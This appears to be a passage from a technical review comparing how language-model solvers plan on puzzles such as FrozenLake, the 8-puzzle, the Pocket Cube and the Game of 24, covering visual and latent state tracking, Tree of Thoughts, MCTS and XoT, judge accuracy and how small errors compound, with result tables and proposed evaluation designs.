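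Xu and colleagues trained one version of the model to imitate shortest routes. They trained the other first on random walks, which taught it to draw legal moves of every kind but not to head for the goal, and then with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model generated ten candidate pictures of the next state. Each scored 1 for a move towards the goal, 0 for a legal move that brought it no closer, and −5 for an illegal move, and training made the higher-scoring candidates more likely. The random walks matter because a model that has only imitated shortest routes produces nearly the same picture ten times, which leaves nothing to compare.

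Like the reward in Ding and colleagues' system, this one comes from an exact solver. A breadth-first search calculates each square's distance from the goal.

| Method | FrozenLake | Maze | MiniBehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text reasoning | 72.0% | 21.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL-7B, trained to write the moves | 68.6% | 60.9% | 31.3% |
| LVM-7B, trained to imitate routes in pictures | 75.4% | 59.0% | 33.8% |
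| LVM-7B, random walks and reinforcement learning | 91.6% | 74.5% | 75.8% |

Pictures gave almost no advantage when the picture model and the text model were trained to imitate the same routes, although their base models also differed. On FrozenLake, the text model reached 74.4% when it wrote out coordinates before the moves, one percentage point below the picture model.

Reinforcement learning accounts for the large lead in the last row. This version was also trained on about 170,000 additional pairs of FrozenLake pictures from the random walks, compared with about 12,800 pairs from shortest routes, but the additional pictures did not help by themselves. When Xu and colleagues followed the random walks with imitation instead of reinforcement learning, the FrozenLake score averaged 61%, below the 75% from imitation alone.

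The text model scored 54% or 60% on FrozenLake when trained with reinforcement learning, depending on the reward, compared with 69% when trained to imitate routes. Xu and colleagues blame errors in turning the picture into words, and about a quarter of the coordinate descriptions from their imitation-trained text model were wrong. But unlike the picture model, the text model had no random-walk stage and received one score for a whole route instead of one for every move. A text model with equivalent training might close some of the gap.

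Picture plans also take more computation. Each picture uses 256 tokens, and FrozenLake plans averaged 819, or just over three pictures. The text model used 11 tokens for the moves alone and 179 with coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length, used 886.

These are short routes on small grids, and the skill generalized poorly to larger ones. The reinforcement-trained model solved 82% of 6-by-6 FrozenLake maps, the largest size it was trained on, but only 20% of 7-by-7 maps.

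### Hidden vectors in place of pictures

A language model represents every token internally as a vector. In latent visual reasoning, the model also includes a few vectors in its reasoning that don't correspond to any word and that it never turns into pixels. During training, a helper picture shows something useful, such as the best path, and an encoder compresses the picture into target vectors. The model learns to produce similar vectors from the puzzle alone, so it doesn't need the helper picture after training.

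Earlier systems used a general-purpose image encoder to make the targets. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Minds*, trained the encoder for the puzzle in three steps:

1. They kept the language model fixed and adjusted the encoder until the four vectors it made from each helper picture led the model to the right answer.
2. They fixed the encoder and trained the language model to predict those four vectors, with a loss that grew with the squared distance from the targets, while also training it to answer from them.
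3. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried random variations of its vectors and learned from those that led to correct routes.

The helper picture for FrozenLake was a heatmap that coloured each square by its value for reaching the goal. Training used 4,550 examples, on grids from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32. The comparison included the reinforcement-trained version of Visual Planning; DiffThinker, which generates images with a diffusion model; and VaLR, the best of five earlier hidden-vector methods. Each result for a grid size comes from 100 test maps.

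| Method | 8×8 | 16×16 | 24×24 | 32×32 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to write the moves | 84% | 65% | 41% | 18% | 52.0% |
| Visual Planning | 88% | 62% | 48% | 35% | 58.3% |
| DiffThinker | 92% | 68% | 53% | 44% | 64.3% |
| VaLR | 91% | 78% | 57% | 36% | 65.5% |
| Trained encoder | 94% | 79% | 63% | 52% | 72.0% |
| Trained encoder and reinforcement learning | 96% | 82% | 67% | 55% | 75.0% |

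The full method beat DiffThinker, the best image generator, by 10.7 points. It took 272 milliseconds per puzzle, compared with 260 for the base model, roughly 820 for Visual Planning and roughly 910 for DiffThinker.

Four of the five earlier hidden-vector methods scored below DiffThinker, so hidden vectors are not automatically better than pictures. Most of the gain came from the trained encoder. Before reinforcement learning, the method scored 72.0% with the trained encoder and 57.8% with a general-purpose encoder and the same heatmaps.

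Kang and colleagues state that all the methods used the same data, but they don't make clear whether the image generators learned from the heatmaps, as the earlier hidden-vector methods did. If they didn't, that could account for part of the 10.7-point difference, because a heatmap contains far more guidance than a sequence of correct states. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because a version whose helper pictures showed only the best path reached 68.0% without reinforcement learning, still 3.7 points above DiffThinker.

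The table also has no text model that writes out coordinates, so it cannot show whether hidden vectors work better than a written state. In practice, hidden vectors are harder to check, because a program can find illegal moves in a text grid or a clear picture but cannot easily find them in four vectors.

### Unseen rules and unfamiliar mazes

Written layouts do not guarantee good plans either. In *Rule-Compliant Visual Spatial Planning for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2026), each maze comes with a rule in plain English, for example that the next move from an orange square must be up. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on some rules and tested it on 300 mazes with different rules. It solved 65.3% when it wrote only the moves, 69.0% (eleven more mazes) when it first wrote coordinates, and 67.0% (five more) when it first wrote a text grid.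 But what appears to be the same moves-only model scores 70.3% elsewhere in the paper, higher than both, so these results are not good evidence that the layouts helped.

Chen and colleagues' own system reached 90.0%, but it used outside programs to inspect squares, carry out moves and check the rule. Its lead is therefore weak evidence about how a model should represent a maze internally.

Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of written states in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*. They trained copies of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the same 1,000 FrozenLake maps, and changed only how the model received the map and what it wrote before answering. The training maps ranged from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6, and the larger test maps from 7 by 7 to 10 by 10. In the hardest set, the goal was at least six rows or columns from the start,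 farther than in any training map.

| Map given as | Model writes | Familiar sizes | Larger maps | Larger maps, distant goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Moves only | 74% | 31% | 1% |
| Picture | Reasons for each move | 80% | 29% | 3% |
| Coordinates | Moves only | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Coordinates | Reasons for each move | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Coordinates | New coordinates after each move | 93% | 88% | 75% |
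| Coordinates | Reasons and new coordinates | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Coordinates | The steps of an A* search | 98% | 89% | 74% |

Models that received coordinates scored 75% on distant goals when they wrote the new state after each move, up from 7% when they did not. Nothing else changed, so this is strong evidence that trained state tracking helps a model follow longer routes. The same change added only six points on familiar sizes, so a test limited to those sizes would not have shown most of the benefit.

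The cause of the gap between picture and coordinate inputs is less certain. A model that receives a picture must first find the holes, and the main comparison includes no model that receives a picture and then writes coordinates.

Neuhaus and colleagues also tested LatentUM, which receives a picture and produces hidden visual tokens for the state after each move. It solved 99% of maps of familiar sizes, but 27% of larger maps and 4% of those with distant goals, so success on familiar mazes didn't extend to longer ones. The tokens may not be the cause of this drop, because LatentUM also differs from the coordinate models in its base model and input. The result also doesn't apply directly to Kang and colleagues' method, which was trained on much larger grids.

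Mirage, another hidden-vector method, can be compared more closely because it was trained on the same 1,000 maps. It solved 76% of maps of sizes seen in training, while a model trained to write only the moves solved 78%. But in Kang and colleagues' experiment, Mirage beat moves-only training by five percentage points.

The coordinate models' 95% and 98% aren't directly comparable with Visual Planning's 92% and MVoT's 86% on FrozenLake. Xu and colleagues trained on 4,000 maps, supplied pictures, and accepted only shortest routes, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues accepted any safe route. MVoT's figure comes from predicting the result of given moves.

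Training on more varied solutions improved the coordinate models further. Neuhaus and colleagues kept the same 1,000 maps but trained on every shortest route through each one instead of just one. On larger maps with distant goals, the score of the model that writes reasons and coordinates rose from 83% to 91%.

Winding routes remained difficult even on small maps. On maps of familiar sizes where every shortest route needed moves in all four directions, the model trained on one route per map solved 14% and the A* version solved 52%. When the shortest routes needed at least eight turns, the A* version solved 10% of maps of familiar sizes and 1% of larger ones. A real A* search would solve all of these maps, so the A* version had learned to imitate the written steps without carrying them out reliably on unfamiliar layouts. Training it on another 1,000 maps that required all four directions raised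 its score on larger maps of this kind from 17% to 55%.

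## Head-to-head results on the same puzzles

The results so far come from different puzzles, models and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The XoT paper has the fullest direct comparison. Ding and colleagues ran ToT, their own system and several simpler methods on the same three puzzles. This table shows the share of puzzles each method solved with GPT-4, with the average number of GPT-4 calls per puzzle in brackets.

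| Method | Game of 24 | 8-puzzle | Pocket Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 10.22% (1) | 1.68% (1) | 1.09% (1) |
| Chain of thought | 4.38% (1) | 7.56% (1) | 1.09% (1) |
| Most common answer from 10 chains | 4.38% (10) | 8.40% (10) | 1.09% (10) |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 1 | 34.31% (23.50) | 3.36% (27.49) | 11.48% (16.39) |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 3 | 60.58% (39.83) | 13.45% (54.13) | 19.57% (56.58) |
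| MCTS alone | 62.77% (0) | 51.26% (0) | 46.44% (0) |
| XoT, one revision | 74.45% (1.38) | 93.28% (1.48) | 77.60% (1.54) |
| XoT, three revisions | 85.40% (1.78) | 95.80% (1.61) | 83.61% (2.00) |

On the Game of 24, ToT and MCTS alone performed almost equally, solving 83 and 86 of the 137 test puzzles. On the other two types of puzzle, MCTS alone solved at least twice as many as ToT, and XoT solved more than four times as many.

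With GPT-3.5, ToT lost most of its advantage on the Game of 24, while XoT did slightly better than with GPT-4:

| Method | Game of 24 | 8-puzzle | Pocket Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2.19% (1) | 0% (1) | 0% (1) |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 3 | 10.22% (43.96) | 6.72% (55.86) | 17.49% (58.72) |
| XoT, three revisions | 90.51% (1.72) | 63.03% (2.29) | 84.70% (2.01) |

The row for ten chains is not a useful baseline because Ding and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero for every model. Ten chains from the same prompt are then nearly identical, so the vote added almost nothing.

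### Why Tree of Thoughts does better on arithmetic

In the Game of 24, a state is only a short list of numbers, which the model can easily update. The list shrinks with every move, and when two numbers remain, the judge has only six results to check.

The spatial puzzles don't get simpler in this way. A quarter turn of one face of the Pocket Cube moves 12 of its 24 stickers, and the model has to place each one correctly in a text description of six faces. A cube two turns from the solution can look as scrambled as one four turns away, and checking by trial whether two turns would solve it means considering 81 pairs of turns. The 8-puzzle has simpler moves, but the test puzzles take up to nine of them, so there are more chances for a wrong layout or a bad rating.

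In one test, Ding and colleagues gave GPT-4 the path found by the search with its last move removed and asked it to finish the puzzle. GPT-4 reached the goal on 43% of the Game of 24 puzzles and 40% of the 8-puzzles, but only 6% of the cubes. The search had found a correct path for about 85 of the 183 cubes, so choosing the last move at random from the nine possible turns would solve about nine cubes. GPT-4 solved 11 and GPT-3.5 solved 10.

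A labelling error may have contributed to this. In the paper's worked example for its cube prompts, turning the upper face changes the face labelled "Down", which that turn cannot affect. Every step is correct if "Front", "Down", "Left" and "Right" are read as the right, front, bottom and left faces, respectively. The search program doesn't use these labels, but the language model had to reason from them. If the test cubes had the same labels, the scores for chain of thought and ToT understate what GPT-4 could do.

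### What the search program had that the tree lacked

MCTS used at least several hundred training puzzles and an exact simulator, while ToT had a few worked examples and a written explanation of the rules. XoT also got up to three more attempts after its path failed, while ToT gave one answer. The comparison is therefore between two whole systems, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the search algorithm.

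Ding and colleagues fine-tuned one language model, LLaMA-2-13B, on the training puzzles paired with their answers. It solved 2% of the Game of 24 tests and none of the others. Training puzzles can still be useful to a language model, depending on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained a smaller LLaMA model on worked solutions and paired it with a trained judge, and it solved 65% of its Game of 24 tests with breadth-first search. That is close to the score of MCTS alone in Ding and colleagues' tests, although the test puzzles differed.

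The puzzles were also very shallow. Ding and colleagues used 8-puzzle layouts within nine slides of a goal that has the gap in a corner. Exactly 419 unsolved layouts are that close, about 0.2% of all solvable layouts. The team generated 419 puzzles, so they probably used every one of these layouts, 300 for training and 119 for testing.

Four turns of the cube, each chosen from nine, make 9⁴ = 6,561 sequences. Many of these end in the same position, and only 2,232 of the 3,674,160 possible cubes can be solved in four turns or fewer. A breadth-first search using the same simulator and no network would solve every test puzzle almost instantly, but the paper doesn't include that baseline. MCTS alone failed on about half of the spatial puzzles because its search was poorly guided and ran only 20 simulations per move.

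### How much the revisions owe to the language model

XoT's advantage over MCTS alone comes entirely from revision. The paper prints its score without revision for the cube, and the figures for the other two puzzles follow from the share of failures that the first revision repaired. In numbers of puzzles solved:

| | Game of 24 (137) | 8-puzzle (119) | Pocket Cube (183) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS alone | 86 | 61 | 85 |
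| XoT with GPT-4, no revision | 85 | 62 | 84 |
| XoT with GPT-4, one revision | 102 | 111 | 142 |
| XoT with GPT-3.5, no revision | 84 | 59 | 83 |
| XoT with GPT-3.5, one revision | 109 | 71 | 136 |
| Simulations per move, first search → revision | 200 → 500 | 20 → 50 | 20 → 500 |

A revision gives MCTS a new starting point, chosen by the language model, and more simulations per move. The paper does not test MCTS with the extra simulations but without the model's advice, so its ablations do not separate the two effects.

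On the 8-puzzle, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had the same amount of extra search, but GPT-4's first revision repaired 49 of 57 failures and GPT-3.5's only 12 of 60, so the language model clearly mattered. GPT-4 may have chosen better places to restart, or it may have corrected the path while writing the answer, since it was also far better at supplying a missing last slide.

On the cube, the two models repaired almost the same share of failures, 58 of 99 and 53 of 100, although neither could find a missing last turn more often than by guessing. The program also ran 25 times as many simulations per move. Most of the gain on the cube therefore probably came from the extra search. On the Game of 24, GPT-3.5 repaired more failures than GPT-4, which also makes it unlikely that the model's judgement explains most of the gain.

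All the scores come from a single run, as Ding and colleagues state in the published version. This matters little for a gap as large as 13% against 96%, but more for the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Game of 24, which is seven puzzles after three revisions.

### Later comparisons of the two kinds of search

*Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Parashar, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compares ToT with RAP, the version of MCTS that uses the language model as its simulator, running both with Llama 3.1 8B. This is a more even comparison because neither method trains a network. The token counts appear to be totals for a whole test set.

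| Method | Blocksworld | Tokens | Game of 24 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 3.5% | 32,000 | 6% | 8,000 |
| Most common answer from 5 chains | 4.5% | 170,000 | 6% | 40,000 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 13.9% | 1.1 million | 1% | 36 million |
| RAP | 46.8% | 490,000 | 1% | 15 million |

On Blocksworld, RAP solved over three times as many problems as ToT with less than half the tokens. On the Game of 24, both searches did worse than a single chain of thought because the small model was too weak to propose or judge equations. ToT also used 4,500 times as many tokens as the single chain. With larger models, ToT worked well, solving 59% of the puzzles with Llama 3.1 70B and 62% with GPT-4o, while no model exceeded 14% with a chain of thought.

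ToT still performed poorly on Blocksworld with a larger model. GPT-4o solved 12% of problems with ToT and 42% with a vote among five chains. With the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, ToT solved fewer problems than a single chain once they needed more than about four steps. Parashar and colleagues suggest that the model's bias towards certain moves adds an error at every level of the tree.

They also took the Pocket Cube task from the XoT paper, and no method they tried solved more than 0.6% of the puzzles. One of these methods was ToT, with which Ding and colleagues had reached 20% using GPT-4, even though this test used a newer model, GPT-4o, and a wider tree. The two versions of ToT must differ in some important detail, perhaps the prompt or how the program obtains each new layout, so the 20% is a poor guide to how ToT would do on the cube in other implementations.

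Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Flow of Reasoning*, found a similar contrast on Blocksworld with Llama 3 8B. On 99 problems that needed six steps, RAP solved 69 and breadth-first ToT solved 5. They took similar times, at 466 and 399 seconds per solution. But RAP's reward counts the goal conditions that a state meets, so its better result may come from the reward as much as from MCTS.

Yu and colleagues also reran XoT with the same small model. XoT solved 20% of their Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 21% for ToT, and 5% of the 183 cubes, compared with none for ToT. These scores are surprisingly low, because in the original experiment the search alone found correct paths for 46% of the cubes and the language model only had to copy them. Either the small model often failed to copy a path, or the search in the rerun was weaker. XoT's high scores therefore also depend on implementation details.

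None of these studies gave each method the same budget. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) recommend counting both prompt and generated tokens, because one call may be many times longer than another. At equal budgets on the Game of 24, ToT clearly beat a vote among chains when both used GPT-4, but lost to it when both used GPT-3.5. With GPT-4, the vote stopped improving early, so a larger budget would not have closed the gap.

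Their experiments on this puzzle also show that a cheaper judge can cut the cost of ToT far more than its success rate. With GPT-4 as both generator and judge, ToT solved 76% of 100 puzzles for $159.87. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, it solved 72% for $33.53. Choosing states at random lowered the score steeply, so ToT still needs a judge.

### Visualization-of-Thought beside a search

No published study appears to compare VoT with either ToT or trained MCTS on the same tasks and model. Ding and colleagues did not test VoT, and Wu and colleagues did not test a tree search.

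The closest study is *VisuoThink* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used harder versions of Wu and colleagues' navigation and tiling tasks. In navigation, the model had to give the exact number of squares for each move as well as the direction. In tiling, it had to fill the rectangle by naming the squares that each piece covers.

They compared five methods. The third was VoT with written feedback from a program after each move, though the model still drew the state itself. In the fourth, the program supplied the correct state. The fifth added a search in which the model sampled three candidate moves at each step, continued each one to the end, and voted for the most promising. The table covers 31 maps with four straight stretches and 119 tiling problems with two missing pieces.

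| Method | GPT-4o, maps | GPT-4o, tiling | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, maps | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 3.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| VoT | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| VoT with written feedback | 9.7% | 12.6% | 22.6% | 10.1% |
| Correct state after each move | 32.3% | 19.3% | 38.7% | 80.7% |
| Correct state and search | 61.3% | 51.2% | 61.3% | 84.0% |

VoT by itself was no better than a chain of thought on these harder tasks. Correct states and search produced larger gains, and how much each contributed depended on the model. On tiling, Claude went from 12 solved problems to 96 with correct states, and then to 100 with search. GPT-4o went from 15 to 23, and then to 61.

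With GPT-4o, the full system solved 94% of maps with three stretches but only 19% of those with five. On a separate set of geometry problems, sampling more candidates at each step improved results at first and then worsened them, apparently because the model made more mistakes when it had more options to judge.

All methods had a limit of ten steps per path, but the search continues three candidates to the end at every step, which can take 3 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 165 steps in total. Raising the limit per path from 10 to 20 steps improved navigation by 54.1% for GPT-4o and 48.4% for Claude, so part of the search's advantage might disappear if the single path could continue for longer. The search also differs from ToT and full MCTS because it evaluates finished continuations and commits to one move after each vote.

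*Visualizing Thought* (2025) combines the two ideas instead of comparing them. Its method has GPT-4o work with diagrams of the problem, and adds verification and backtracking. With this method, GPT-4o solved 90.2% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, about 55 points more than without it. On harder problems it solved 78%, against about 24% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The headline comparison doesn't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the backtracking.

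### A fair three-way test

A fair test would run VoT, ToT and MCTS with the same language model on one puzzle. The 8-puzzle would work well because a program can calculate the length of the shortest solution for every layout. Researchers could pick 100 random layouts at each of several solution lengths, such as 10, 15, 20 and 25 moves, and plot each method's success rate against solution length. With 100 puzzles per length, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance when success rates are near 50%, so small differences would need more puzzles or repeated runs.

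In each of two rounds, all three methods should have the same simulator access. In the first, the language model works out every new layout itself, whether in VoT's drawings, ToT's states or MCTS's simulations. In the second, a program supplies the correct board after each move. VoT then follows a single path with perfect drawings, so any remaining advantage of ToT or MCTS must come from exploring alternatives. Comparing the two rounds would also show how much wrong layouts lower each method's results.

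The budget should be a fixed number of tokens per puzzle, including prompts, ratings and failed attempts. If one VoT answer uses 1,000 tokens and a tree search uses 50,000, VoT should get 50 attempts, with enough randomness for them to differ. All three methods should have the same access to a program that checks finished plans, because detecting a failed plan allows another attempt. Testing at several budgets would be better than testing at one, since the method that does best at 5,000 tokens may not at 100,000.

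MCTS with a trained network should be tested separately. The researchers should report how much computation its training took and offer the same training puzzles to the language model, as worked examples or for fine-tuning. Some test puzzles should be deeper than any in the training set. To measure what the language model's advice adds, the researchers should also run MCTS with the larger number of simulations from the start, and with restarts at random steps. They should run an ordinary breadth-first search on every puzzle to check whether a method that needs an exact simulator is worth using instead of a few lines of code that use the same simulator.

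## Finding out which part of a solver is failing

A solver can score low because its model proposed bad moves, lost track of the board, rejected good states or ran out of budget, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Each fault needs a different remedy. For example, a larger tree won't help much if the boards in it are wrong. A solver may also keep returning to the same boards, which correcting them won't fix. On small puzzles, a designer can locate the fault because ordinary code can do most of the solver's jobs perfectly.

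### Replacing one part at a time

The designer runs the solver on a fixed set of puzzles, then gives one job at a time to a perfect replacement and leaves everything else unchanged:

1. Save every state, proposed move and rating from the original run.
2. Have a program update the state after each move.
3. Return that job to the model, and have a program list every legal move in place of the model's proposals.
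4. Return the proposals to the model, and have a program rate the states. For the Game of 24, it can try all remaining sequences. For the 8-puzzle, it can store the distance to the goal from all 181,440 solvable layouts.
5. Bring back the original judge and double the budget.

Suppose the model keeps the state correct on 50% of puzzles, the judge keeps a good branch on 40%, and the two faults are independent. The solver then succeeds on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of puzzles. Exact states would raise the success rate to 40%, and a perfect judge would raise it to 50%, so the judge is the bigger problem. But if the judge kept a good branch on only 5% of puzzles, exact states would raise the success rate from 2.5% to just 5%. A repair can look useless while another fault remains, so replacing two parts together is worth trying when no single replacement helps.

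The VisuoThink experiments included a replacement of this kind. When given correct states, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved most of the tiling problems, so state tracking had been its main weakness. GPT-4o, by contrast, gained far more from the added search.

*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) describes the same design for a planner that simulates its moves. The true result of each step replaces the simulated one, while the proposer and the judge stay the same. *IMWM* (2026) reports such a test on planners that predict future states as hidden vectors. When the real environment replaced the predictor, the planner barely improved overall across two tasks and did worse on one of them. The remaining failures occurred because the search did not find good actions within its budget.

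Measuring each part's error rate is easier than replacing the part, but the least accurate part isn't always the one to repair. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the prediction error of similar planners into two components. One component dominated in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the other component gave a better ranking of the possible actions.

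It also helps to count different kinds of failure separately, because a single success rate could hide which kind a change reduces. In *SIMMER* (2026), GPT-5.4's plans contained an average of 1.75 steps that failed immediately and 1.11 hidden hazards that caused trouble later. State tracking cut the immediate failures to 0.69 but left the hazards almost unchanged at 1.13. Safety checks halved the hazards but hardly changed the immediate failures.

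In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Hamm and Ajanovic (2026) tested each job of a Tree of Thoughts solver separately before running the whole solver. They used Blocksworld and Qwen3 14B, a small open model with an optional thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The table shows how many of 50 cases the model got right with prompts in ordinary English.

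| Job | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| List every legal move | 1 | 48 |
| Name one next move that is legal | 23 | 43 |
| Name one next move that is optimal | 12 | 34 |
| Update the state | 34 | 44 |
| Check whether a plan reaches the goal | 48 | 48 |
| Decide whether a state is new enough to explore | 26 | 50 |

The model could check a finished plan even with thinking off, so the goal test was not the problem. Its wrong answers showed that it confused picking up a block from the table with unstacking it from another block. Adding one example of the difference raised the number of legal next moves from 23 to 40 with thinking off, and from 43 to 50 with it on. The basic tree search solved no problems without that example, so its apparent failure to plan was partly a misunderstanding of the rules.

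With thinking on and depth-first search, the full solver solved 47 of 50 problems that needed at most eight moves, using an average of 330,000 tokens. Hamm and Ajanovic expected it to do better if it proposed a move in one call and updated the state in another. Instead, it solved 45, probably because more calls gave the model more chances to make a mistake, and used an average of 686,000 tokens. Separating the two jobs is useful for diagnosis but can make the solver worse. GPT-5 solved every Blocksworld problem it was given without using a tree, so a stronger model should be tried before a long repair.

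### How small errors multiply

If a judge keeps the right branch 90% of the time at each level, and its errors are independent, the probability that the right branch survives is 0.9³ = 0.73 after three levels and 0.9⁹ = 0.39 after nine. The table gives the probabilities for other accuracies. The Game of 24 has three levels, Ding and colleagues limited their 8-puzzles to nine, and the hardest 8-puzzles take 31 moves to solve.

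| Right at each level | 3 levels | 9 levels | 31 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 39% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 63% | 20% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 73% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around to find how many steps a model can complete before its chance of success falls to a chosen level:

```
number of steps = ln(chance of success) / ln(accuracy per step)
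```

A solver that gets each move right 90% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a plan of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the possible plan about ten times longer, so a small gain in accuracy on single moves can decide whether a solver can handle long puzzles.

The calculation can also estimate a solver's per-level accuracy from its score. With b = 1, Tree of Thoughts solved 45% of Game of 24 puzzles with GPT-4. The cube root of 0.45 is 0.77, so the proposer and judge together kept a solvable state about 77% of the time, on average, at each of the three levels.

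Real errors are often not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompts supplied both the plan and the knowledge, so the task required no planning. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

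To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier turns. Even with a completely correct history, the models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The models also made more new errors when the history contained more errors, although reasoning models did not show this effect. For a model that does, raising its first-step accuracy to the power of the number of steps overestimates its success on long tasks. A search program can avoid the effect of past errors by sending the model only the current, correct state instead of the whole history.

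Joo and Klabjan (2026) show mathematically in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that keeping several branches reduces the damage from a bad rating. A search that keeps one state loses the solution when a single wrong candidate outscores all the right ones, while a search that keeps five loses it only when five wrong candidates do.

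Generating more candidates helps if the right move was missing, but it also gives a noisy judge more chances to score a wrong move above the right one. Suppose there is one right candidate, and each wrong one has an independent 10% chance of outscoring it. At least one wrong candidate ranks above the right one 41% of the time when there are five wrong candidates, and 88% of the time when there are twenty. If the program keeps the five highest-scoring states, the right one drops out only 4% of the time, even with twenty wrong candidates.

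A judge tends to make similar errors on similar states, so the real risk can be higher. In the crossword experiments, GPT-4 rejected correct words because they were rare, and asking it again may not have helped. Joo and Klabjan therefore keep states that score well but differ from one another. On mathematics problems, this improved searches guided by a trained judge by an average of 17% to 35% without further training.

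### How accurate a judge has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how a search's results depend on its judge. Their tasks were to turn questions into SQL database queries, using 400 questions from the Spider collection and 300 from the harder Bird collection, and to solve 500 GSM8K mathematics problems by writing short Python programs.

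CodeLlama-13B wrote the candidate programs in all three methods. In re-ranking, the simplest method, it wrote five complete programs and the judge picked one. In iterative correction, it revised a program for up to ten rounds. The tree search, a kind of MCTS, added one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. It rated an unfinished program by having CodeLlama complete it in several ways and taking the judge's highest score.

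The researchers built simulated judges from the correct answers. A judge with 90% accuracy returned the true score 90% of the time and flipped it otherwise, so a score of 1 became 0. Re-ranking improved steadily as the judge became more accurate. Tree search did worse than both other methods when the judge was 80% accurate or less, but it improved sharply at 90% and began to beat them.

The rise may be so steep because the judge's errors compound when a search relies on it repeatedly. Suppose a judge labels each of five candidates, one right and four wrong, as right or wrong, and the program breaks ties at random. The program then picks the right candidate 55% of the time if the judge is 80% accurate, and 75% of the time if it is 90% accurate. Re-ranking makes this choice only once, but a search that has to make it three times in a row stays on the right path 17% of the time with the first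 judge and 42% with the second.

Even with a perfect judge, tree search was only moderately more accurate than re-ranking. On Spider, tree search answered 76.2% of the questions correctly and re-ranking 71.0%. On Bird, the scores were 29.3% and 27.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a sample of 100 mathematics problems, tree search solved 73%, but the difference from re-ranking was not statistically significant either.

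Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than re-ranking. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, an average question from Bird took 24 seconds with re-ranking and 405 seconds with tree search. Tree search spent most of its time completing unfinished programs. Rating the unfinished programs directly would have been faster, but the models struggled with this in early trials.

The language models of the time were mostly far below 90% accuracy. Given one right and one wrong program, GPT-4-Turbo scored the right one higher in about 76% of cases on the two SQL collections and 94% on mathematics. GPT-3.5 did so in 64% to 72%. The researchers then ran each program and gave the judge the result, which raised GPT-3.5 to about 90% on SQL. Tree search still scored 66.0% on Spider, slightly below the 67.0% from re-ranking. This suggests that 90% accuracy on a fixed set of pairs was not enough for tree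 search to beat re-ranking, perhaps because a search keeps producing new programs that the judge can score wrongly.

Chen and colleagues also examined 61 cases in which re-ranking found the right answer and tree search did not. In 35 of them, the judge had scored a wrong program above a right one. In the other 26, the search had stopped before finding a right program. A designer can make the same distinction from any solver's log. If the log contains a solvable state that the solver dropped, the judge failed. If it contains no solvable state, either the proposer failed to generate one or the budget was too small.

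The 90% threshold comes from one generator, five samples and these tasks, and it may be different for other puzzles. The search also had no basis for choosing among early programs when a perfect judge scored them all zero because none was right yet.

Later studies tried stronger judges. *When Reasoning Beats Scale* (Anjum, 2025) tested a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters as the judge on the same Spider questions. The model preferred the correct query in 51% of pairs, no better than guessing, and in 78% after a program had filtered out queries that did not run. Allowing more than 1,024 tokens of reasoning barely helped. The study tested only re-ranking, so it does not show whether such a judge would help a tree search.

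In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used a judge trained specifically to rate steps in mathematical solutions. Over 23 problem sets, picking the best of eight complete solutions gave the correct answer 72.7% of the time. Beam search scored 71.9% and MCTS 71.2%, and both used more computation. Best-first search scored only 46%, because it relies most heavily on comparing the scores of unfinished solutions.

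At least one of the eight solutions was right for 79.8% of the problems, so the judge missed some right answers even among finished solutions. Its scores were also less reliable early on, with a correlation with correctness of about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. A tree search depends on those early scores to decide which branches to keep.

The average score of every search method fell substantially when *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) replaced a trained judge with the ratings of Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker judge. These later studies all used small models. A current frontier model may well pass the 90% mark on short puzzle states, since GPT-4-Turbo passed it on school mathematics. A designer can test this by comparing the model's ratings with an exact solver's.

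### State tracking and exploration on the 8-puzzle

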